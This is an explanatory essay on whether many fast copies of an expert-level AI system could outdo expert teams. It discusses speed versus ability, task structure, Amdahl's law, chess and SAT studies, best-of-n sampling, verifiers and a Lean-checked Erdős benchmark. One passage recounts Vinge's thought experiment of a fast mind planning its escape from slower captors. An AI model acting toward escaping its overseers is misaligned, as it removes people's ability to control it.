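# Can a faster or more numerous reasoning system outperform expert teams without being smarter than any individual expert?

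## Speed, number and ability as separate things

A machine could surpass people at intellectual work by thinking faster than they do, by running as many copies at once, or by being more able than any of them. The word "superintelligence" covers all three, but a machine can have the first two without the third. For example, a program might do research mathematics about as well as a competent professional, but no better. If its owner runs a thousand copies, each working fifty times faster than a person, then in one calendar year each copy does fifty years of work and the group does 50,000 years. Ten leading specialists who spent five years on the same problem would do fifty years of work between them. Whether the copies would beat the specialists depends on the kind of problem, how the copies divide it, and how anyone finds out that a solution is right.

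The cost of running many copies of a system may not be an obstacle for long. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if present trends hold. At that rate, a budget that pays for one copy now would pay for about a thousand in five years (4⁵ = 1,024). The additional copies would not need to be trained separately, because the owner can duplicate the program and its memory exactly.

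### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

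Bostrom's example of speed is an emulation, a software copy of a human brain, that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which such an emulation writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that rate equal about four and a half years of work, so the thesis need not be better than one the original brain would have written. Quality of thought is separate from speed, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains it using the gap between people and other animals. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made a similar point when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at great speed, would ever arrive at a human insight.

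The question allows a system advantages in speed and number, but not in quality of reasoning. It also sets a lower bar than Bostrom did. He reserved "collective superintelligence" for systems far beyond present human groups, which is why AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* counts companies as strong examples of collective intelligence that still fall short of the term. Genewein and colleagues also ask for much more than beating a team of ten. For them, a superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. Ten thousand experts would supply 100,000 years of work in that decade, twice what the thousand mathematicians manage in one year.

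When individuals differ in talent, a larger population can include more gifted ones. Bostrom imagined a planet, MegaEarth, so populous that if one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive at the same time. Copies of one program do not differ in talent, so MegaEarth is a poor guide to what they could do.

The three advantages are also hard to keep separate because a system with one might use it to acquire the others. A large enough crowd of competent programmers could perhaps write a program cleverer than any of them. According to the reading-group guide, Bostrom held that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but may be equal in what they can do indirectly. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) went further, concluding that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with a person's range of abilities,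 is the same thing as superintelligence because it could take all three forms. That follows only if a system is credited with everything it might build. Genewein and colleagues don't give humans that credit, since people could then "solve" any task by inventing a superintelligence and handing the task over. It makes sense to treat the thousand copies the same way, and to count a win they achieve by building something smarter as a win for the smarter system.

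Speed and number also differ from each other. A reasoner fifty times faster than a person can do the work of fifty people by taking their jobs in turn, but fifty people cannot always do the work of the fast reasoner, because some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones and because people must spend time communicating. The reading-group guide infers that a comparable fast system can do anything a collective can, at least as well. It discusses one possible exception, the variety of knowledge and approaches in a mixed group, but suggests that a fast system could try different approaches at different times. This answer seems inadequate for a system that has only one way of looking at a problem.

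### Holding individual ability fixed

Speed and ability are harder to separate than Bostrom's labels suggest. Many AI programs can stop at any moment with an answer, and the answer improves the longer they run. A chess program that examines a position for ten minutes plays better than the same program with one second. For this reason, Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, doubted that speed and intelligence can easily be clearly distinguished. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings do not, it has more time to reason before each decision, and an observer may well interpret its better decisions as greater intelligence.

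Individual ability is what one person, or one copy of a system, can do alone in a fixed amount of its own thinking time. If a mathematician and a program that thinks 50 times as fast each get forty hours of thinking time, the mathematician needs a working week and the program needs 48 minutes. If they produce work of the same standard, their individual ability is equal. Serial speed is the number of steps of thought one reasoner completes, one after another, in an hour of clock time. Parallel copies run at the same time, on the same problem or on different parts of it. Under this definition of ability, both serial speed and the number of parallel copies can vary without changing individual ability.

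This definition leaves two problems. People and programs share no unit of thought, so whoever makes the comparison has to choose an exchange rate between hours of human attention and the text a model writes as it works. A generous rate makes the program look better than it is. Learning is a harder problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that AIs running fast and in parallel could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that people discovered five years ago. After such training, a program might well be better than every specialist in the area, and speed and number would then have produced greater individual ability. To keep ability fixed, one can let the copies learn on the job, as the members of an expert team do, but not let them begin with training that already puts each of them ahead of the experts.

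### Three senses of "outperform"

In the reading-group guide's comparison, a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. "Outperform" can likewise mean working faster, doing more work or doing better work.

If the ten specialists would need five years to finish a proof and the copies finish it in a month, the copies outperform them in one sense. Higher serial speed shortens the work directly, while extra copies help only to the extent that the work can be divided. Sometimes finishing sooner is all that matters, as when defenders have to repair a security flaw before an attacker finds it.

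The copies outperform the team in another sense if they solve more problems in the same five years. This is the easiest kind of win to believe in, because a thousand copies working on a thousand unrelated problems of ordinary difficulty don't need to split up any problem or communicate with each other.

It is disputed whether greater speed or numbers alone can produce results that an expert team would never reach. "Never" here has to mean "not in any time the team will have", because a patient person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation given enough time. A proof that takes 50,000 years of competent work would occupy ten specialists for 5,000 years, so they would never finish it, although each step is within their ability. A system with enough speed or numbers could finish it, so a result out of the team's reach is not by itself evidence that the system is smarter.

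It is still disputed whether speed and numbers are enough to solve a problem that needs an idea competent people would not have, however long they worked. Genewein and colleagues lean towards thinking that quantity would be enough overall. They accept that running more instances does not make any instance more intelligent, but find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence. Their report also gives a good reason to doubt this. Adding computing power to brute-force search fails on almost everything except toy problems, even on chess, and the breakthroughs came from better ways of deciding where to search. If a hard research problem is like chess, 50,000 years of competent work could be spent searching in the wrong places.

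### Breadth across fields

The condition "not smarter than any individual expert" was made for people and fits language models poorly. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and in the process it learns about hundreds of fields. Yampolskiy observed that the machines of 2020 could already translate between hundreds of languages. If we compare range of knowledge, a current model is ahead of everyone, so it already fails the condition.

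The comparison has to be made field by field. A model counts as no smarter than any individual expert if it is no better at topology than a good topologist, no better at statistics than a good statistician, and so on for every other field. Even so, Genewein and colleagues suggest that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and above it in none, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and full superintelligence.

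The field-by-field test misses the ability to combine knowledge across fields. Suppose the solution to a geometry question depends on a trick that only coding theorists use. The geometer has never seen the trick and the coding theorist has never seen the question, so neither can solve it alone. A model trained on both can solve it without being better than either expert in their own subject.

The advantage of breadth shrinks against a team, because a team can recruit a coding theorist. But somebody must first suspect that coding theory is relevant, and the two specialists must then learn enough of each other's language to talk. The choice of opponent matters because humanity as a whole covers every field. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that Bostrom wanted to compare machines with the combined intellectual capability of humanity as well as with the individual. A model that beats an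 expert team by joining two subjects wins through breadth rather than speed or number, so a fair test of either would give the experts the same range of subjects.

### How a task combines many efforts

In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, the psychologist Ivan Steiner (1966) traced a group's results to the nature of its task, the resources and motivation of its members, and their coordination. He classified tasks by how the members' efforts combine.

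In an additive task, the members' efforts add up. *Group Problem Solving*, a course outline from the University of Oregon, gives the tug-of-war as its example. In a disjunctive task, one success is enough, as when a group works on a mathematics problem and hands in the answer of whichever member solved it. In a conjunctive task, every part must succeed. Climbers on one rope move at the pace of the slowest, and a proof that uses twenty lemmas (intermediate results) fails if one of them is false.

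The odds are very different when one success is enough than when every part must be right. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a job has ten parts, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that the whole job is right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

*Task performance*, another Oregon outline, predicts that a group will exceed its best member on an additive task but only match its best member on a disjunctive one. Even on a disjunctive task, a thousand equally competent copies of a language model can do better than one copy usually does. The model's output is usually partly random, so its attempts vary in quality, and the best of a thousand can be far above its usual standard.

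Research tends to mix these kinds of task. Suppose that a theorem needs twenty lemmas and that a single copy has a 10% chance of proving any one of them. Working alone, with one try at each, it has a 0.1²⁰ chance of proving them all, which is effectively zero. If fifty of the thousand copies try each lemma, the chance of getting all twenty rises to about 90%. This gain requires no increase in ability, but it rests on generous assumptions: someone already knows which twenty lemmas to prove, the copies fail independently of each other, and somebody can pick the sound proof out of fifty candidates. The calculation also leaves out what Steiner calls process loss, which is what a group loses through poor coordination or motivation.

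According to *The Task Space*, researchers agree that the task matters a great deal, but it remains unclear under which specific conditions interacting groups outperform people working separately. The paper cites a 1940 study by Husband that found an advantage for groups on puzzles requiring originality and insight.

### Agents, verifiers and proof assistants

In practice the thousand mathematicians would be agents. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a file editor, a search function or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). To repair a faulty program, for example, the model writes a command to open the relevant file, and the surrounding software runs the command and returns the result. The model then proposes a change, the software runs the program again, and the loop continues until the fault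 is fixed or the budget runs out. An operator can create a thousand agents by starting the same loop a thousand times.

A verifier is any procedure that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Some verifiers are quick and certain, such as multiplying the factors to check a claimed factorisation of a large number. Programmers use test suites, which are collections of inputs with known correct outputs. These catch many errors but miss those that nobody thought to test for. In chemistry, the verifier may be an experiment that takes weeks. In a disjunctive task, one success in a thousand attempts is enough only if somebody has a verifier to identify it.

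Mathematics has an unusually strict verifier in the proof assistant, software such as the widely used Lean that checks every step of a proof. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author states the claim in Lean's formal language, writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, and shows that their sum is 2(a + b). A small core program tests each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI agent wrote the proof, which is one reason much of the AI-written mathematics of 2026 came with Lean proofs. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant to ask, so a person still has to read the statement, though not necessarily the thousands of lines of proof beneath it.

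## What faster thinking gains

Suppose one of the thousand mathematicians works alone. This program thinks fifty times as fast as a person but is no better at mathematics, so a proof that would take a competent person fifty weeks takes it one. If it follows the same chain of thought as the person, it reaches the same conclusion and makes any mistake the person would have made in week thirty. It could also work for the full fifty weeks and do about 48 years of work. That would give it time to recheck the step from week thirty, try a second approach if the first fails, and work through cases a person would have had to skip.

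A faster system can use its speed to finish the same work sooner or to think for longer. Only the second gain depends on how time affects the quality of thought, because 48 years of competent work might not produce the idea that a cleverer mathematician would have had in a month.

Faster thinking may not shorten a task proportionally, because some steps don't depend on the thinker's speed. *Superintelligence 5* supposes that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. But the fast person would be ten times faster only if the web pages also loaded ten times faster.

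### Work that does not speed up

Most projects contain stretches that quick thinking cannot shorten. A chemist waits for a reaction, and an AI researcher waits for a training run on a limited supply of computing power. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the project as a whole:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the project's time spent thinking, and s is the factor by which the thinking speeds up. A 100-day project with 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting has f = 0.6. Thinking fifty times faster cuts the 60 days to 1.2, so the project takes 41.2 days, which is about 2.4 times faster. Even an infinitely fast thinker would have to wait 40 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5. Going from fifty-fold to a hundred-fold would save another 0.6 days.

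| Share of time spent thinking (f) | Speed-up if thought is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thought is 50 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

Pure mathematics belongs near the bottom of the table, especially where a proof assistant checks the work. Laboratory science belongs nearer the top.

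The law assumes that the plan of work stays the same, but a fast thinker has good reason to change the plan, because thinking takes it much less time while waiting takes as long as before. It could spend four times as long designing its experiments, which means 240 days of thought, or 4.8 days at its speed. If the better design halves the waiting to 20 days, the project takes 24.8 days, which is four times faster than the original and well past the limit of 2.5. Nobody can say in general how far thought can replace experiment, and in some fields it may hardly do so at all.

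A fast mind would also find the outside world very slow. To a mind running at fifty times human speed, a ten-day experiment would seem to last 500 days. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thought such a mind might cope in part by being tiny or living in a virtual world.

An opponent's slowness is an advantage to a faster thinker. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for ten years while about five minutes passed for the captors, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape. He called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity" because it is faster than a human mind but otherwise no more capable. The law still applies to the escape itself if it depends on a captor opening a door.

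### How fast current models run

A language model writes its reasoning as a series of tokens, pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Widely used models typically produce between 50 and 200 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 4,500 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 250, so the model writes 30 times faster than people speak and 18 times faster than they read. The fifty-fold figure in the example is therefore plausible. However, words per minute is a poor way to compare speeds of thought, because much of a person's thinking never turns into words, and models often write out steps that an expert would skip.

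The hardware could in principle go much faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimated that the components of digital minds could run ten million times as fast as neurons and communicate about two million times as fast. Models gain very little of this speed when they write. One reason is that each token depends on the tokens before it, so the model must write them in order. Another is that for every token, the chips must read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If there are 200 gigabytes of parameters and the chips can together read 20,000 gigabytes a second, the model cannot write more than 100 tokens a second, however quickly the chips do arithmetic.

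To get around this limit, engineers can spread a model over more chips, although the chips then lose time exchanging intermediate results. They can also have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. Some specialised chips hold parameters in faster on-chip memory and produce more than a thousand tokens a second with certain models. But running a model below its top speed is cheaper per token, because one reading of the parameters can then serve many requests at once. An owner therefore has to choose between running a few fast copies and many slow ones on the same hardware.

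Agents work more slowly than their writing speed suggests, because they have to wait for their tools. If a coding agent spends half its time running tests and half writing, a tenfold increase in writing speed makes it only 1.8 times as fast overall.

### Time and skill in people

Chess is convenient for testing whether more thinking time can replace ability, because players have numerical ratings, clocks limit how long they think, and computer programs can evaluate their moves.

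*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared the same 20 grandmasters in slow and fast tournaments in Wijk aan Zee, the Netherlands, in 1998 and 1999. The slow games allowed about three minutes a move and the fast ones 7.5 seconds. A chess program checked the moves in 104 pairs of games, each pair between the same two players, against its own choices. It skipped familiar openings and typical forced checkmates. In the slow games, 20% of the scored moves were worse than the program's choice, compared with 27% in the fast games. The mistakes were also larger in the fast games, where the average loss per move was 0.38 pawns, compared with 0.20 in the slow ones. Having 24 times as much thinking time therefore roughly halved the average loss.

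Garry Kasparov's results give a rough estimate of how much thinking time improves expert play. When he played several masters or grandmasters simultaneously, and so had less time for each board, he performed at a rating of 2646 instead of 2750. Under the standard rating formula, Kasparov with normal time would take about 65% of the points against Kasparov with less time. Gobet and Simon, who compared the ratings, considered the drop small and concluded that expert play rests mainly on fast recognition. Van Harreveld and colleagues pointed out that the drop would have moved him from first in the world to about sixtieth. At that rank, he would still have been among the best players in the world.

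There are exceptions. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) judged that Magnus Carlsen plausibly played better in the tiebreak of the 2018 world chess championship than in the twelve regulation games, although he had a quarter of the usual time. The tiebreak lasted only three games, so he may just have had a good day.

Extra time mostly leaves the ranking of chess players unchanged. Vidulich and Tsang cite a study by Burns in which players' ranks in five-minute games accounted for 64% to 81% of the variance in their ranks at slow chess. They also describe an experiment in which Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes for each position and asked them to think aloud. Both stronger and weaker players ended up with better moves than they first mentioned, particularly in difficult positions. In those positions, the stronger players kept their first idea only 22% of the time.

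*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) examined more than 215,000 moves by professional chess players. In slow games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in the player's chance of finding the engine's best move. The extra thinking probably didn't cause the drop, because players spend longer on positions they find hard and get those positions wrong more often. Players with more time left on the clock made slightly better moves.

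Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, found that stronger chess players gained proportionally more from extra time than weaker ones did. They studied endgame positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the correct result of every move. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a certain win into a draw or loss, or a certain draw into a loss. In three-minute games between amateurs on the internet, the blunder rate fell steeply as the time left on the clock increased to about ten seconds, and having more time than that made little difference.

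Anderson and colleagues found that the difficulty of a position, measured by the share of legal moves that were blunders, mattered more than time or skill. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left erred less often in positions where 40% of moves were blunders than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left did in positions where 80% were.

A randomised study of the SAT, a university admissions test, suggests something similar. *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance* (Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2005) analysed results from 1,929 American students who took parts of the test with standard time, time and a half or double time. It split those without learning disabilities into three ability groups based on earlier test scores. In mathematics, time and a half raised the middle group's scores by about 43 points on the SAT scale when each section had its own time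 limit. The lowest group gained nothing, averaging 14.9 raw points against 15.2 at standard time. For the middle and top groups, double time was no better than time and a half.

Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT* reports a study by Howard Wainer and colleagues that found a steadier pattern in mathematics, where "the more able, the greater the improvement". The two studies differ on whether middle- or high-ability students gain most, but both suggest that time helps people who already have a method that works. Mandinach and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary question, where a student who does not know the word will probably not get it by staring at it longer.

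Experts benefit from more time to think, so a fast system of expert ability would probably gain from its speed. The studies also suggest that a weak system could not make up for its weakness by running quickly. But they cover only seconds, minutes and hours, and no one has tested how well a club player would do with decades to consider a move.

### Longer reasoning in language models

RE-Bench, a test published in 2024 by the evaluation organisation METR, compared AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning. Given two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours, and they scored about twice as high as the best agent when given 32 hours spread over several attempts. The agents produced and tested solutions much faster than people, which helps to explain their early lead,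 but they gained less from each additional hour. These agents are now two years out of date, so the scores don't describe present systems, but the reversal still shows that testing only one time budget would have given a simple and misleading answer.

Defining individual ability as what a reasoner can do in a fixed amount of thinking time has a weakness, because a person and a program can perform equally well given two hours but very differently given thirty-two. If a system will use its speed to do decades of thinking, matching an expert over a forty-hour week is only weak evidence that it would match one over that longer period.

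A more direct test is to make one model think for longer without retraining it, as Muennighoff and colleagues did in *s1* (2025). Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, they replaced the ending with the word "Wait", so it continued and sometimes corrected itself. Its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two correct answers. With more repetition the gains flattened, and the model could fall into loops.

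Longer reasoning can also do harm. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, by Gema and colleagues (2025), describes tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned longer. Some were simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, which distracted certain models more the longer they reasoned. Gema and colleagues had looked for tasks of this kind, so their results give little indication of how common the problem is. Early errors can also carry through to the end of a long chain of reasoning.

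### The sped-up dog

These experiments cannot settle whether some ideas are beyond a given mind at any speed. Vinge's question about the sped-up dog suggests he suspected that some are. He used the term "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than clock speed.

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be as far above people as people are above insects. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. He holds that human brains are such computers, so they can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can think, limited only by their speed and memory, both of which technology can increase.

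Vinge and Deutsch would probably agree about the dog. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even the most elaborate animal behaviour comes from programs in the genes and involves no creativity (Patel, in *David Deutsch*). A faster dog would run the same programs faster. He guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind if somebody could install one, which would mean that the ape mainly lacks the software. Vinge and Deutsch disagree about whether there is another step above people. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch says that humans reached the capacity to explain things in a single jump, and that believing in truths only superhumans could explain is like believing in the supernatural.

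If Deutsch is right, a fast system with human-level understanding is limited only by time and memory. But his argument applies only to people and AGIs, and in 2019 he did not believe any existing program could think in this sense.

Commenters on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* object to the premise about memory because a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory and a brain has a fixed amount. Deutsch answers that people extend their memory with pencil and paper. One commenter replies that the understanding then belongs to the person and the notebook together. He says he could have taught his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of logic, but the child would not have known what any of it was for and could not have worked it out again after forgetting it.

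This objection is weaker when the goal is only to outperform a team of experts. A proof that passes a proof assistant is correct whether or not its author understands it deeply. Understanding matters more for finding the proof. A person with enough paper could emulate a greater mathematician's mind step by step, but only with a description of that mind to work from. Universality implies that the person could eventually reach the idea the proof needs, but it doesn't establish how long that would take.

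Deutsch concedes that there are problems nobody could solve within the age of the universe, and gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. If a computer checks every trip, making it fifty times faster lets it handle only one more city in the same time. In 1962, Bellman and, separately, Held and Karp published a cleverer method that needs only about 400 million steps for 20 cities. For a problem of that size, the method helps more than making the computer a hundred million times faster. A fast reasoner could look for such a method instead of checking trips, but whether it would find one depends on its ability as well as its speed.

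Patel says that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level on a national literacy survey, which includes people who cannot total a bank deposit slip. He asks Deutsch whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answers that they differ from physicists in culture and interest rather than hardware, much as an English speaker who never cares enough to learn Mandarin will not speak it. Patel objects that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch replies that some trait nobody has measured might lead different parents to treat such twins alike. That is possible, but Patel's explanation, that people differ in cognitive power, needs fewer unknown causes.

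Even if Deutsch is right about people, a fast system still faces this difficulty. If the difference between a novice and a physicist is software, then a mind improves by changing its software, and running the old software faster does not change it. Vinge thought that a mind which stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble a "repeating tape loop". A language model could reach this point much earlier. Its parameters usually do not change while it works, so anything it learns on the job must fit into its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. At 100 tokens a second, a window of a million tokens fills up in less than three hours. The model must then condense its work into notes and continue from those, losing whatever they leave out. A mathematician sees the subject differently after 48 years of study, and it is unclear how much of that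 change a model with fixed parameters could replace with notes, even a great many of them.

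## Many attempts at the same problem

A thousand copies that all try the same problem don't have to divide it or talk to each other. As with the ten people who each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that every attempt fails. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, this is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon applied this formula to groups of people in 1955. In earlier experiments, groups of four had solved certain puzzles more often than individuals did, which looked like a benefit of working together. Lorge and Solomon pointed out that a group of four would do better than an individual even if its members never spoke, because it has four chances of including someone who can solve the puzzle.

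With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success and 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance, but if p is 0, no number of attempts helps. It can be hard to tell which case applies, because even when p is 0.001, a hundred attempts will all fail about 90% of the time.

Coverage is the share of problems that at least one of n attempts solves. It depends on how successes are spread across problems as well as on the average success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a set of a hundred problems. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, a thousand attempts at each will solve nearly all of them. If it always solves one problem and never solves the other 99, coverage will stay at 1% however many attempts it makes.

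Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. To estimate it for k attempts, they made a larger number N, counted the c correct ones, and worked out the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N would include a correct one:

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. If two attempts out of ten are correct, the chance that a random three of the ten include at least one correct attempt is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Coverage is the average of this chance over all the problems.

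A model given many attempts at a problem can sometimes outperform stronger models given one. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, one model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts per problem with this model also solved more than one attempt with either of two stronger models, at less than a third of the cost. The models are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative.

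A small model called Gemma-2B did much worse on programming-contest problems. Its coverage rose more than 300-fold, from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. If each attempt had had the same 0.02% chance of solving any problem, 10,000 attempts would have covered about 86% of them, so most of the problems must have been far harder for the model than its average suggests. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts each.

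### How good the best attempt gets

Many tasks have no single right answer, and success depends on the quality of the best attempt. If we treat the quality of each attempt as a random draw from a distribution, the value of making many attempts depends on the shape of the distribution's upper end.

If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 1 attempt in 740 lies more than three standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean, and about 1 in a billion lies more than six above. Going from three to six therefore takes more than a million times as many attempts.

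A Pareto distribution has a much heavier upper tail. The chance that quality exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the minimum quality and a smaller α means a heavier tail. On average, one attempt in n exceeds m × n^(1/α), which grows as a power of n. The table compares the two distributions, with α = 2 for the Pareto.

| Attempts (n) | Normal: level one attempt in n exceeds, in standard deviations above the mean | Pareto: level one attempt in n exceeds, as a multiple of the minimum |
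|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.0 | 31,600 |

Making more attempts can compensate for a small deficit in ability, but not a large one. Suppose ten experts and a thousand copies of a system each make one attempt, and the quality of attempts in both groups follows the same normal distribution. On average, the experts' best attempt will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the copies' best about 3.2. The copies' best would still be better on average if their mean were one standard deviation below the experts'. If it were two below, they would need about 3,000 attempts to match the experts, and if it were four below, tens of millions.

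If the quality of attempts is heavy-tailed, the copies could make up a much larger deficit. Some measures of research success, such as citations per paper, do have heavy tails, but citations vary partly because scientists differ in talent, resources and choice of subject. A thousand copies of one program differ only by chance, so the quality of their attempts could vary much less. There might also be a level of quality that no attempt can exceed, which is equivalent to p = 0.

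### Recognising the good attempt

If nobody can tell which of a thousand attempts is best, the one chosen will be no better on average than a single attempt. An imperfect judge recovers part of the gain. If quality and the judge's scores both follow normal distributions with a correlation of r between them, the top-scoring attempt is on average r times as far above the mean as the true best. With r = 0.5, the top-scoring of a thousand attempts averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the true best.

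Brown and colleagues showed how large the loss can be. On a set of mathematics problems, the share that one model solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answers without an answer key, by taking the most common answer or by using a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model had produced a right answer to nearly every problem, but often so rarely that a wrong answer was more common.

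A test suite passes or fails each program instead of scoring it, but some faulty programs pass. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and f the chance that it is wrong but passes the tests anyway. If every correct program passes and the copies keep trying until something does, the result is correct with probability

a / (a + f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. If a is 2% and f is 1%, the copies end up with a correct program two-thirds of the time, whether they can make a hundred attempts or a billion, so an expert whose first attempt is right 70% of the time does better.

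Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took programs that had passed the usual tests for two sets of short programming tasks and ran them through much more thorough tests. Weaker models produced a larger share of programs that passed the usual tests but failed the thorough ones. For several of these models, the share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

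More attempts could even make the results worse. Problems that a model fails to solve in its first few tries tend to be hard, so a program that first passes on the fiftieth try is more likely to be wrong than one that passes early. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing. If a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

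These limits depend on the tests as much as on the models. Better tests would make f smaller, and some of the thousand copies could write them. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open how the results would change with tests written by models. Tests that reject correct programs are a lesser problem, because the copies can usually try again. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected at least one solution already known to be correct.

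### Repeated attempts at open problems

A proof assistant brings f close to zero, so mathematics is the field best suited to many attempts. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose ones that seemed difficult and interesting, and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, an AI agent must write a proof or disproof that passes Lean's checks.

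Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five. The total cost rose from roughly $20,000 for the fixed-budget run to more than $220,000, which is about eleven times the cost for two and a half times as many solutions.

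| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The gain came partly from longer attempts, not just more of them, since every solution to the three additional conjectures cost more than $300. Astra had already disproved conjecture 1 in the original run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count that solution towards the score because it cost $405, which was over budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of a cheaper model, which let each attempt overspend.

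Conjecture 548 is better evidence that repeated attempts help. Astra's failed attempt in the original run cost more than $500, but a later attempt succeeded for $363. The change of set-up might explain the difference, though chance is the simpler explanation.

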